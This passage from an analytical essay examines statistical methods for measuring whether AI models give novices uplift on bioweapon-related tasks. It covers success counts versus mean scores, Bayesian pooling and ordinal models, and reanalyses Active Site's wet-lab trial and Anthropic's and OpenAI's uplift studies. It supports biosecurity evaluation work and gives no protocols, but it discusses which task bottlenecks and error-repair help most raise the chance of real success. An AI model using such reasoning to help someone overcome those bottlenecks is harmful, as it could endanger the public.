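A researcher can also move the threshold after seeing the data. According to Royston and colleagues, trying every possible cut-off and keeping the one with the smallest p-value raises the false alarm rate from 5 percent to between 25 and 50 percent. It also exaggerates the effect. In a trial of 207 patients with a liver disease, they looked for the age at which the risk of death rises. The best cut-off was 45 years when they considered age alone and 65 years when they took other risk factors into account. At 65, older patients appeared to have 4.2 times the death rate of younger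 ones. When Royston and colleagues repeatedly chose cut-offs in one half of the data and applied them to the other half, the typical ratio was only 1.8.

If a study reports only one threshold and did not name it in advance, readers cannot tell whether another threshold would have produced a different answer. A mean leaves less room for this kind of choice, though researchers can still adjust the rubric or choose which tasks to include.

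Small studies can also make a threshold look better than it is. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 people in which two variables had a true correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable at the median always weakens the true correlation, but by chance it strengthened the observed correlation in 24 percent of the samples. When the true correlation was 0.10, this happened in 41 percent. OpenAI's comparisons within each group also involved 50 people. If a study of that size shows a clearer difference in success rates than in mean scores, that is weak evidence that counting successes was the right method.

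Dichotomising scores makes real effects harder to detect, which is especially harmful in uplift studies, where missing an effect is more dangerous than reporting a false one. Some researchers defend this loss of power as caution, arguing that any effect still detected must be strong. MacCallum and colleagues reject this argument, pointing out that nobody would recommend smaller samples or less reliable measurements for the same reason.

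### What an average assumes

Marcus called OpenAI's threshold arbitrary and wasteful, and also argued that nobody knows how a threshold in the experiment relates to what would matter in the real world. OpenAI's participants worked alone for a few hours on artificial tasks. A determined group could work together for much longer and learn from its mistakes. A plan that scores 6 after an afternoon, a failure under the threshold of 8, might be good enough after several months of revision. Marcus therefore saw "zero reason to get much comfort" from the threshold results.

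OpenAI also expects the level at which access to information becomes dangerous to change as it gets easier to turn information into physical threats, for instance through cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. A threshold that was reasonable in 2024 could be too high a few years later, even if the tasks and the rubric stayed the same.

Marcus still found the counts alarming, because the experts' counts favoured GPT-4 on all five tasks, and five coin tosses have only a 1 in 32 chance of all landing tails. That comparison somewhat overstates the evidence, because coin tosses are independent and the same fifty experts did all five tasks. But it is consistent to say that a threshold with an unknown meaning can raise concern but cannot offer much reassurance.

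The reply to Marcus is that a mean has the same problem, because it counts every point equally. If three people improve from 2 to 4, they add six points, while one person who improves from 5 to 10 adds only five. Few people would consider the first result more dangerous. MacCallum and colleagues also rely on equal points in their example of four people, where they assume that the scale has roughly equal intervals.

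OpenAI's rubric casts doubt on the assumption. OpenAI warned that its accuracy scores were "not linearly additive", because people who made early mistakes also lost the points for later steps. Correcting one early mistake could therefore add several points, while improving a later step might add one or none. We also know no more about how points relate to real danger than about how thresholds do.

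How much the two assumptions matter, though, depends on the question. If AI access makes people more likely to reach every mark on the scale, the mean will rise however many points the researchers assign to each level of quality. Unequal points are then a minor problem for someone who wants to know whether the model helps at all. They are a serious problem when the model helps some people and hinders others, because the sign of the average difference may depend on how many points each level gets. They are also a serious problem when someone wants to treat the size of the gain as a measure of danger.

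### Average scores as an early warning

The average score can also rise long before anyone succeeds. Suppose a developer tests a series of models, each with 25 people, and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each new model raises everyone's score by one point, and the threshold for success is 8.

| Mean score | Share of people expected to reach 8 | Chance that nobody in an arm of 25 reaches 8 |
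|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 91% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 56% |
| 6 | 9% | 9% |
| 7 | 25% | less than 0.1% |

A developer who counts successes will probably still have seen none after the mean has risen from 3 to 5. Two models later, a quarter of the participants succeed. A developer who compares means would detect each one-point rise about 75 percent of the time, and would probably know well before that point that the models were becoming more helpful.

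This is a strong argument for averaging in a study meant to give early warning, like OpenAI's. A developer needs time to build safeguards, so evidence that arrives with the first successes may come too late. But the argument depends on the table's assumption that everyone improves together. If a new model enabled a few people to succeed and did nothing for the rest, the mean would give little warning.

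The mean score can also rise when participants are no better able to carry out the task. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details. It suggested that this might explain the gain in completeness, because language models tend to write at length, while people who search the internet don't always write down everything they find.

### Apparently sudden abilities in language models

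AI researchers have had a similar argument about the models themselves. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. Performance was close to random until models reached a certain size, then rose well above random, and nobody could have predicted the change by extrapolating from the smaller models. On three-digit addition, for example, accuracy was 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. If dangerous abilities appeared like this, developers might get no warning.

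Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method usually produced the apparent jump in ability. Researchers had given a model 1 for an entirely correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, and the digits are independent, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability q⁵. As q rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy starts near zero and then climbs sharply, from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent.

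Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on multiplication and addition problems with long answers appeared to jump as the models grew. When they rescored the same answers by the number of digits the model would have to change, performance improved smoothly. They also found, by asking many more questions, that even the smallest models were sometimes completely right, at rates above chance. These models had looked incapable partly because earlier tests had too few questions to catch rare successes. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed sudden abilities.

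The paper supports the early-warning argument, but it doesn't show that partial scores are better measures of success. Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from four correct digits out of five. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. A weapon plan that depends on many correct steps could resemble a long sum, where gradual improvement in each step leads to sudden success. The jump in successes would then be real, and the smoother average would be useful because it rose earlier.

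Later research suggests that some abrupt jumps remain even when scoring gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues doubt that the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared as completely as the 2023 paper suggested. They note that one of its graphs used a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10 to 100 percent can look gradual. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models during training on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured both accuracy and the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, which gives credit for near misses. Both improved abruptly once the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures of the text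 that small models produced.

Other evidence points towards gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that examined more than 5,700 models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jump on any of them. A recent text, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested. All-or-nothing scoring probably created many of the early jumps, but some abilities probably do arrive abruptly on any measure. A developer should therefore treat a rising average as a warning, but should not assume that a flat one rules out a sudden change in the next model.

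In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that could reconcile some of these findings. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao's team trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random starting conditions. They then tested whether the models could add numbers longer than any they had seen in training. At many sizes the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but average accuracy rose more gradually.

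Zhao and colleagues also calculated the share of models that scored above 20 percent, which is a success rate with a low threshold. Apart from one early jump, that share also climbed steadily. Counting can evidently provide an early warning when the threshold is low and there are hundreds of results at each stage. Uplift studies that count near-perfect plans among 25 people have a high threshold and few results.

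## The case for modelling partial progress

Researchers can keep success as the primary outcome, because success is what people fear, and also record how far each person got. They can then fit a statistical model that uses the partial progress and combines data from several tasks, which lets them learn more from a study in which few people succeed.

Active Site, a research non-profit, modelled partial progress in its 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices. Slightly fewer people completed the main outcome with AI than without it, but most measures of progress favoured the AI group. The trial shows that modelling can add information beyond a count of successes, but that its results depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

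### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. The AI arm could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The control arm could use the internet, but the researchers blocked language models on its devices and network.

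The five tasks used harmless materials to model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final measurement of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked.

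Participants submitted their samples under secret codes, and staff assessed the samples in mixed batches without knowing which arm each came from. Success meant passing a laboratory measurement, so the trial largely avoided the disagreements that arise when graders score written plans.

The trial's primary outcome, registered before it began, was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Active Site chose this outcome because someone who failed any one task could not make the virus. The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as not completing all three, which kept the randomly assigned groups intact.

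### Successes and milestones

Four people in the AI arm completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the control arm. The table also shows each task separately. The risk ratio is the AI arm's success rate divided by the control arm's, and the p-values come from one-sided Fisher's exact tests.

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
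| Handling liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.290 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the primary outcome's risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result. If one more person had finished in the AI arm and one fewer in the control arm, the risk ratio would have been 1.23.

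The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent succeeded with AI and 62.5 percent without it, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable than the main one because access to AI could have affected who kept attending. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

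People in the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average than the control arm, and typically needed three attempts rather than four. Speed is also a form of partial progress, and some researchers base their whole comparison on it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by the independent evaluator METR, gave participants eight hours to make a computer program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This method doesn't require a fixed threshold for success, but it only works for tasks on which researchers can measure performance as people work.

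In the laboratory trial, the researchers had also preregistered an easier standard, called a milestone, for each task. A larger share of the AI arm than of the other arm reached it in cell culture (75.3 percent compared with 64.5), molecular cloning (28.6 compared with 23.7) and RNA measurement (18.2 compared with 9.2). The arms were almost level in virus production, at 13.0 and 13.2 percent. None of the differences was statistically significant.

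A milestone measures partial progress only if everyone has to pass it to reach the goal. In the virus production task, fourteen people in the AI arm succeeded but only ten met the milestone, so at least four succeeded without meeting it. The milestone was related to success but not required for it, and an analyst who treated it as a halfway point would have misjudged those people.

### Combining the tasks

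Because so few people finished most tasks, the researchers also analysed all five tasks together. They used Bayesian models, which start from a prior (a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data) and update it with the results. Their preferred model has two main parts.

One part describes a person's chance of success on a task. If pᵢⱼ is the chance that person i succeeds at task j, the model is roughly:

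log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ + uᵢ + bⱼxᵢ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, aⱼ is how easy the task is, uᵢ is the person's general skill, and bⱼ is the effect of AI access on that task. The variable xᵢ is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm.

The skill term matters because people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at others. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each arm would have succeeded at both. At least four did in the AI arm, and at least five in the control arm. A model that treated the 765 results as coming from 765 different people would overstate the evidence.

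The other part is partial pooling, which estimates the effects on the five tasks together. An analyst could estimate each effect separately, but the estimates would be very uncertain. The analyst could instead assume that AI access has the same effect on every task, which is unlikely. Partial pooling is a compromise. It treats the five effects as draws from a bell curve whose mean is the average effect and whose standard deviation, τ, is the amount by which effects differ between tasks. Each task's estimate then moves towards the average:

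pooled estimate = w × (the task's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the average), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the task's own estimate. A task with few successes has a large s, so its estimate moves a lot. If the tasks differ greatly, τ is large and the estimates hardly move.

The next table applies this formula to the trial's counts. It leaves out individual skill, so its figures are an illustration and differ from the researchers' own estimates. The effects are odds ratios: the odds of success in the AI arm divided by the odds in the control arm. The effects on most tasks lie within a factor of about seven of the average when τ is 1, and within a factor of about two when τ is 0.3.

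| Task | Own odds ratio | Pooled, tasks very different (τ = 1) | Pooled, tasks similar (τ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| Cell culture | 1.79 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Virus production | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| RNA measurement | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.44 |

If the tasks are similar, the other four outweigh the apparent harm in cloning, and the estimate for cloning becomes a small benefit. If the tasks are very different, the estimate still points to harm. Five tasks provide little information about how much the effects vary, so the prior for τ can influence the answer even when the priors constrain the results only loosely, as in this trial.

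### What the pooled model found

The model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the model and its priors are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio lies in that interval. The estimated probability that AI access helped at all was 77.8 percent.

The researchers also used the model to predict the effect on a new task of the same general kind. The predicted risk ratio was 1.42, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability of a positive effect. The paper's abstract reports this figure, which applies to a single hypothetical task, but a reader could easily mistake it for a 42 percent increase in people completing the whole sequence.

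Modelling partial progress makes the interval for the core tasks about half as wide as the one from the raw counts, measured on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios. Counting successes alone would have required roughly four times as many people to reach the same precision.

But the model also reversed the direction of the result, from 0.79 to 1.32. A simple Bayesian analysis of four successes against five, with every success rate equally plausible beforehand, gives a probability of a little over a third that AI access helped. The pooled model more than doubles that probability by using results from other tasks and its own assumptions. Someone who cares only about whether people complete the sequence has to decide whether success at growing cells is good evidence of that.

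The tasks may not have been alike. In their conversations with the AI models, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. AI access may therefore have helped with one task and not the other, in which case pooling the results would hide a real difference. Participants also had to grow cells successfully before attempting virus production, so an advantage in the first task could have carried over into the second, yet the statistical model counts the two results as separate signs of a general effect.

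The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, once they knew that few people had succeeded. They compared four models by cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts each result from the others. Scores nearer zero are better. Of the two models that included individual skill, the one that pooled the tasks scored −309.0 and the one that treated them separately scored −310.8. The two models without skill scored −362.7 and −364.9. The data therefore strongly supported including skill but gave little reason to prefer pooling the tasks.

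All four models gave broadly similar estimates of the overall effect but differed on individual tasks, so the choice of model is less of a concern for the overall effect than for cloning or virus production alone. Researchers who see a disappointing primary outcome may still go looking for a more interesting one. Future trials could avoid this by registering the pooled model and its priors in advance.

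### How far each person got

The pooled model still uses only success and failure. For more detail, the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it, and recorded the furthest step each person reached. The AI arm was ahead at all but the final step of cloning.

They then fitted an ordinal model to each task, without pooling. If Y is the furthest step a person reached, the model for each step k is:

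log(P(Y ≥ k) / P(Y < k)) = cₖ + βx

The values of cₖ allow some steps to be much harder than others, but the effect of AI access, β, is the same at every step. So if AI access doubles the odds of getting past the first step, it also doubles the odds of finishing.

An ordinal model uses only the order of the steps, so researchers don't have to decide whether starting a task is worth one point or three. It also resembles counting successes at every threshold at once, so they don't have to choose a single threshold.

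The probability that AI access helped people get further was between 80.9 and 96.4 percent, depending on the task. These figures concern only the direction of the effect, which could be very small. With weak priors, such a probability is usually close to one minus the one-sided p-value, so the weakest result is roughly comparable to a p-value of 0.19 and the strongest to one of 0.04. All the results favour AI access, but most would not be convincing alone.

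The AI arm led at 21 of 22 steps, but those leads are not independent of each other. Anyone who reaches the fourth step has already passed the first three, so an arm in which more people start will probably stay ahead for a while. More people in the AI arm started the tasks, which could account for part of its lead at later steps.

Comparing the odds ratios for reaching a milestone and for finishing gives a rough check on the assumption of a constant effect. In cell culture they were similar, at 1.68 and 1.79. In cloning the ratio was 1.29 at the milestone and 0.82 at the end. That difference could easily be due to chance, since only 26 people finished the task. But if it were real, a single odds ratio would combine an early advantage with a final disadvantage, and the final step matters most to someone worried about weapons.

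Random assignment makes the whole arms comparable, but not the groups of participants who reach a late step. Among those who reached the cloning milestone, 12 of 22 finished in the AI arm and 14 of 18 in the control arm. This difference does not show that AI access hindered the last step. If the models helped weaker participants reach the milestone, the AI group at that stage would contain more people who were likely to fail afterwards.

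The researchers argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible if participants ran out of time, and the earlier successes in cell culture fit this explanation. It is less plausible if the last step requires a skill that neither practice nor a chatbot provides. The trial ended after eight weeks, so its results cannot show which is the case.

### Where people got stuck

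Records of progress can also show why people failed, provided that the steps measure what they appear to. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the AI arm's records with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They looked at an early step in the cloning task, where participants had to choose the right materials from a list.

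The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI arm as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded, about 21 percent, which suggested that most people lacked practical laboratory skill. But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked laboratory notebooks and found that only 33 had used the right materials in their final attempt, and only 29 of those had also used a workable method. The success rate in the practical part of the task could therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29).

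The number of successes stayed at 12, but the explanation for it changed. Many people had failed because they made a wrong choice that the models should have been able to advise them on. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could find more uplift. A count of completed tasks could not have supported that prediction.

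The same finding is a reason for caution about the ordinal model, which would have placed some people a step or more too far along. The corrected figures cover only the AI arm, so they do not show whether its lead at that step would disappear. The number of steps is also a matter of choice. Active Site's own summary of the trial divides the tasks into 17 steps and puts the AI arm ahead at 16 of them.

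A repeat of the trial with newer models would be the best check on these interpretations. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Most researchers still study written or computer-based work, where they can also record partial progress. Gupta and colleagues, for example, had experts grade each stage of an attack plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, although they then compared average grades. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* counted the changes needed to correct a participant's answer to some multiple-choice questions with several correct answers.

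### Estimating success rates from full scores

When a study has graded scores, researchers can also estimate a success rate without counting successes. They use all the scores in an arm to estimate the distribution, then calculate how much of it lies above the threshold for success. The medical statistician Janet Peacock and colleagues call this the distributional approach.

In its simplest form, the analyst assumes that scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. If T is the threshold and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, then:

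estimated success rate = 1 − Φ((T − m) / s)

The result is a success rate, which is what people who favour counting want to know. If the assumption holds, it is also more precise than a count, because scores of 6 or 7 help to estimate how many people could reach 8. The table shows how many people the method needs to be as precise as a count of 100 people, allowing for error in estimating both m and s.

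| True success rate | People needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64 |
| 20% | 66 |
| 10% | 62 |
| 4% | 49 |
| 1% | 27 |

The savings are largest when success is rare, which is also when the assumption is hardest to check. In Case A of the imaginary studies at the start, nobody reached 8, but the formula gives success rates of about 0.3 percent in the control arm and 1.9 percent in the AI arm. This sixfold rise is calculated from a one-point rise in the mean and depends entirely on the assumed shape of the upper tail. It could be a valuable early warning, or it could be wrong because something prevents everyone from getting past 7.

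In Case B, the formula gives rates of 15 percent in the AI arm and 4 percent in the control arm, but the observed rates were 20 percent and zero. A single bell curve cannot represent a separate group of high scorers, so the method obscures the pattern that makes Case B alarming.

The biostatisticians James Wason and Shaun Seaman developed a related technique, the augmented binary method, for outcomes that combine a measurement with a yes-or-no condition. *Analysis of responder-based endpoints* gives the example of cancer trials that count a patient as responding to treatment if their tumours shrink by at least 30 percent and no new ones appear. The usual analysis records only whether the patient met both conditions.

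The augmented method models the amount of shrinkage and the appearance of new tumours separately, then combines them. *Improving the analysis of composite endpoints in rare disease trials* explains that the method predicts each patient's probability of responding with and without the treatment, which lets researchers compare the two response rates. A patient whose tumours shrank by 29 percent still counts as a non-responder, but their measurement helps researchers estimate the response rate.

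*Improving the power of clinical trials of rheumatoid arthritis* reports that the method estimated response rates in arthritis trials as precisely as counting responders would with a much larger sample, without increasing false alarms. When the researchers reanalysed an existing trial, the effect was significant with both methods. They recommend specifying the method in advance as a secondary analysis, which could help when a trial ends with a moderate but non-significant result. *Increasing power in the analysis of responder endpoints in rheumatology* notes that the gain may be substantial when many patients score close to the threshold.

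Some uplift studies, such as the virology trial in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, record both points and critical failures. A developer could define success as reaching a certain number of points with no critical failure. Very few plans might meet both conditions, but an augmented analysis could use the full range of points and the frequency of critical failures to estimate how many would. It would have to model the link between points and critical failures, since higher-scoring plans presumably contain fewer critical failures. If it treated them as unrelated, it could badly underestimate the chance that a plan meets both conditions.

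*Augmented binary method for basket trials (ABBA)* extends the method to trials that test one treatment on several diseases. An uplift study with several tasks has a similar structure, so its researchers could combine partial scores with partial pooling across tasks. Their results would then depend on assumptions about the distribution of the scores and the similarity of the tasks. With 25 people in each arm and almost none near the threshold, the researchers would have little data to test either assumption.

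## What a score says about the chance of real success

Averages, counts and fitted models don't establish how a score in a study relates to success outside it. Nobody has measured that relationship for a weapon, but researchers can reason about its shape. Let g(s) be the probability that a person whose work scores s would succeed if they attempted the task in reality. The average of g(s) in an arm is the share of its members who would succeed, and the difference in that share between the arms is the uplift that matters for safety. The ideal choice for f(s), introduced earlier as the value that an analyst assigns to a score, is g(s).

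If g is a straight line, g(s) = a + bs, its average in an arm is a + b × (mean score). Two arms whose means differ by one point then differ by b in their chance of success, however the scores are spread, so comparing means is exact. If g is a step, zero below a threshold and a constant c at or above it, its average is c × (success rate), so only the count of successes matters. If g is a curve that starts almost flat and gets steeper, neither method is exact.

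In the imaginary Cases A and B, the AI arm averaged one point more than the control arm. The table shows the share of people who would succeed under each shape of g.

| Shape of g | Case A, control arm | Case A, AI arm | Case B, control arm | Case B, AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, g = s/10 | 40% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Curve, g = (s/10)⁵ | 2.4% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 15.9% |
| Step from 0 to 1 at a score of 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

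The curve gives a small gain for Case A that would not show up in a count. The gain for Case B is about three times as large, even though the difference in means is the same in both cases.

The height of g matters as well as its shape. In the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic emphasises that even a protocol with a perfect score remains difficult to carry out. If practical difficulties halve the chance of success at every score, they also halve the difference between the arms' chances of success, but the ratio stays the same.

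The same score may also imply a different chance of success in each arm. A person who worked out a plan alone probably understands it, while someone who copied it from a chatbot may not know what to do when something goes wrong. Suppose 12 of 25 people in the AI arm and 5 of 25 in the control arm score 8, and nobody else has any chance of succeeding. If an 8 gives a 5 percent chance of success with a copied plan and a 20 percent chance with one's own, we should expect 0.6 successes in the AI arm and 1 in the control arm. Counting the people who scored 8 would wrongly suggest that AI access made success more likely. Scores can also understate the benefit of AI access, because someone with access could keep asking for help while carrying out the plan, and the plan's score doesn't measure that help.

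### Ten steps that must all go right

When a task has many essential steps, g curves steeply. Suppose a task has ten steps, each worth one point, and a person gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others. The average score is 10q, but the chance of getting all ten right is q¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right (q) | Mean score | Share scoring 8 or more | Share completing all ten steps |
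|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 16.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 38.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 67.8% | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 93.0% | 34.9% |

If AI access raises q from 0.7 to 0.8, the mean score rises by a seventh, the share of people who score at least 8 rises by about three quarters, and the chance of completing the task almost quadruples, from 2.8 to 10.7 percent. Counting the people who score at least 8 therefore understates the relative increase in real success, and averaging scores understates it much more. But the count also greatly overstates how many people succeed, since at q = 0.7, 38 percent score at least 8 and fewer than 3 percent complete the task.

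The shape of g(s), the chance of real success given a score s, depends on what the score describes. If it records a person's only attempt, success requires a 10, so g jumps from 0 to 1 at that score. If it estimates ability, so that a 7 means roughly a 0.7 chance on each step of a fresh attempt, then g(s) = (s/10)¹⁰. Uplift studies are usually closer to the second case, since a participant's plan is a sample of what similar people might produce.

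With a curve like this, the spread of ability matters too. Suppose half of an arm has q = 0.6 and the other half has q = 0.8. The mean score is still 7, but 5.7 percent of people complete the task, twice as many as if everyone had q = 0.7. For any smooth g, the average chance of success is roughly g(m) + ½g″(m)v, where m is the mean score, v is the variance and g″ measures how sharply the curve bends upwards. Reporting only the mean leaves out the second term, which in this example is about as large as the first.

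Real tasks rarely have ten equally hard steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the evaluated processes as prone to failure, often with one or more bottlenecks. Suppose a person has a 0.9 chance of completing each of nine steps and a 0.05 chance of completing the tenth. Their chance of completing the whole task is 1.9 percent. A model that made the nine easier steps certain would add 0.9 points to the mean score and raise the chance of completing the task to 5 percent. A model that instead raised the chance on the hard step to 0.5 would add 0.45 points and raise the chance of completing the task to 19 percent.

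If the main obstacle is manual skill in the laboratory, a written plan doesn't test it. Anthropic was unsure how much such skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. The experts it surveyed generally agreed that unwritten know-how is important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated.

### Repairing errors and working in teams

The ten-step example assumes that one mistake makes the whole attempt fail. In practice, people notice some mistakes and try again. If r is the chance that a person notices and repairs an error in a given step, the chance of eventually getting that step right is q + (1 − q)r.

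| Chance of repairing an error (r) | All ten steps when q = 0.7 | All ten steps when q = 0.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 10.7% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 19.7% | 34.9% | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 53.9% | 66.5% | 1.2 |

Repair makes middling plans more dangerous, which supports Marcus's objection that a failing score in a short experiment should not reassure anyone. It also makes the chance of completing the task rise more evenly with the mean score. Without repair, raising the mean from 5 to 6 adds half a percentage point to that chance, and raising it from 9 to 10 adds 65 points. When r is 0.8, the same increases add about 9 and 18 points, so the mean becomes a fairly good guide to the chance of success.

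AI access may affect r as well as q. If q stays at 0.7 and a chatbot raises r from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of completing the task rises from 20 to 54 percent, even though first drafts score the same as before. There is some evidence that models help with repair. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues estimated that access to language models raised the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points. The confidence interval is very wide, from about 6 to 67 points, but the researchers suggest that correcting errors may explain more of the improvement than explanations or information gathering.

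The models also introduce errors, which a novice may struggle to notice. When experts tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The errors included quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. For novices, then, r may be lowest for the model's own mistakes.

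Teams change the calculation in a similar way. Suppose three people with q = 0.7 each attempt every step independently, and the team can always recognise a correct answer. All three fail on only 2.7 percent of steps, so the team completes all ten steps 76 percent of the time. If the members cannot recognise a correct answer and follow the majority instead, they complete all ten 9 percent of the time. That is still three times the chance for one person working alone. But three people consulting the same chatbot may make the same mistakes, and the advantage then largely disappears.

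A team can also divide the work, so individual scores are a poor guide to what the group could do. Someone who scores 3 might be the only person who can do a step that everyone else has failed. Anthropic tested teams directly with Mythos 5.1, in an exercise about protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. With only five teams and no comparison group working without AI, the exercise cannot show how much the model contributed, although seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been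 impossible without it.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic's published trials show how a developer chooses between summaries when it doesn't know g. In the weapon-planning trial for Claude Opus 4, each group had eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans for Anthropic. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent of the marks, compared with 42 percent for those with the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for those with Claude Opus 4.

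Anthropic divided the AI arm's mean by the control arm's to get an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. It had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk at an acceptable level and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That caution was sensible, because when the control mean is low, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. If the people without AI had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, Opus 4's ratio would have been about 2.9.

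No model could have reached the upper limit, a ratio of 5. The control mean was 25 percent, so even perfect plans from everyone in the AI arm would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also set an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, no model could have reached it either, since the difference could be at most 0.75.

Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Counting only plans without critical failures as successes would have given zero successes in every arm and shown no uplift. Anthropic relied on average scores instead. If the errors can be repaired, the averages were the better measure, because participants with Opus 4 had fewer errors to repair.

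The danger implied by the average scores depends almost entirely on g. If g is a straight line through zero, people with Opus 4 would be about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as people without it. In the ten-step example without repair, moving from 25 to 63 percent of the marks raises the chance of success roughly 10,000-fold, from about one in a million to about 1 percent. Neither number is an estimate of the real risk. Anthropic said it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

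### A typical attempt or the best of many

The same choice arises when researchers test a model alone and can run it many times. A would-be attacker needs only one attempt to work, which suggests looking at the best result, but that result is useful only to an attacker who can recognise it.

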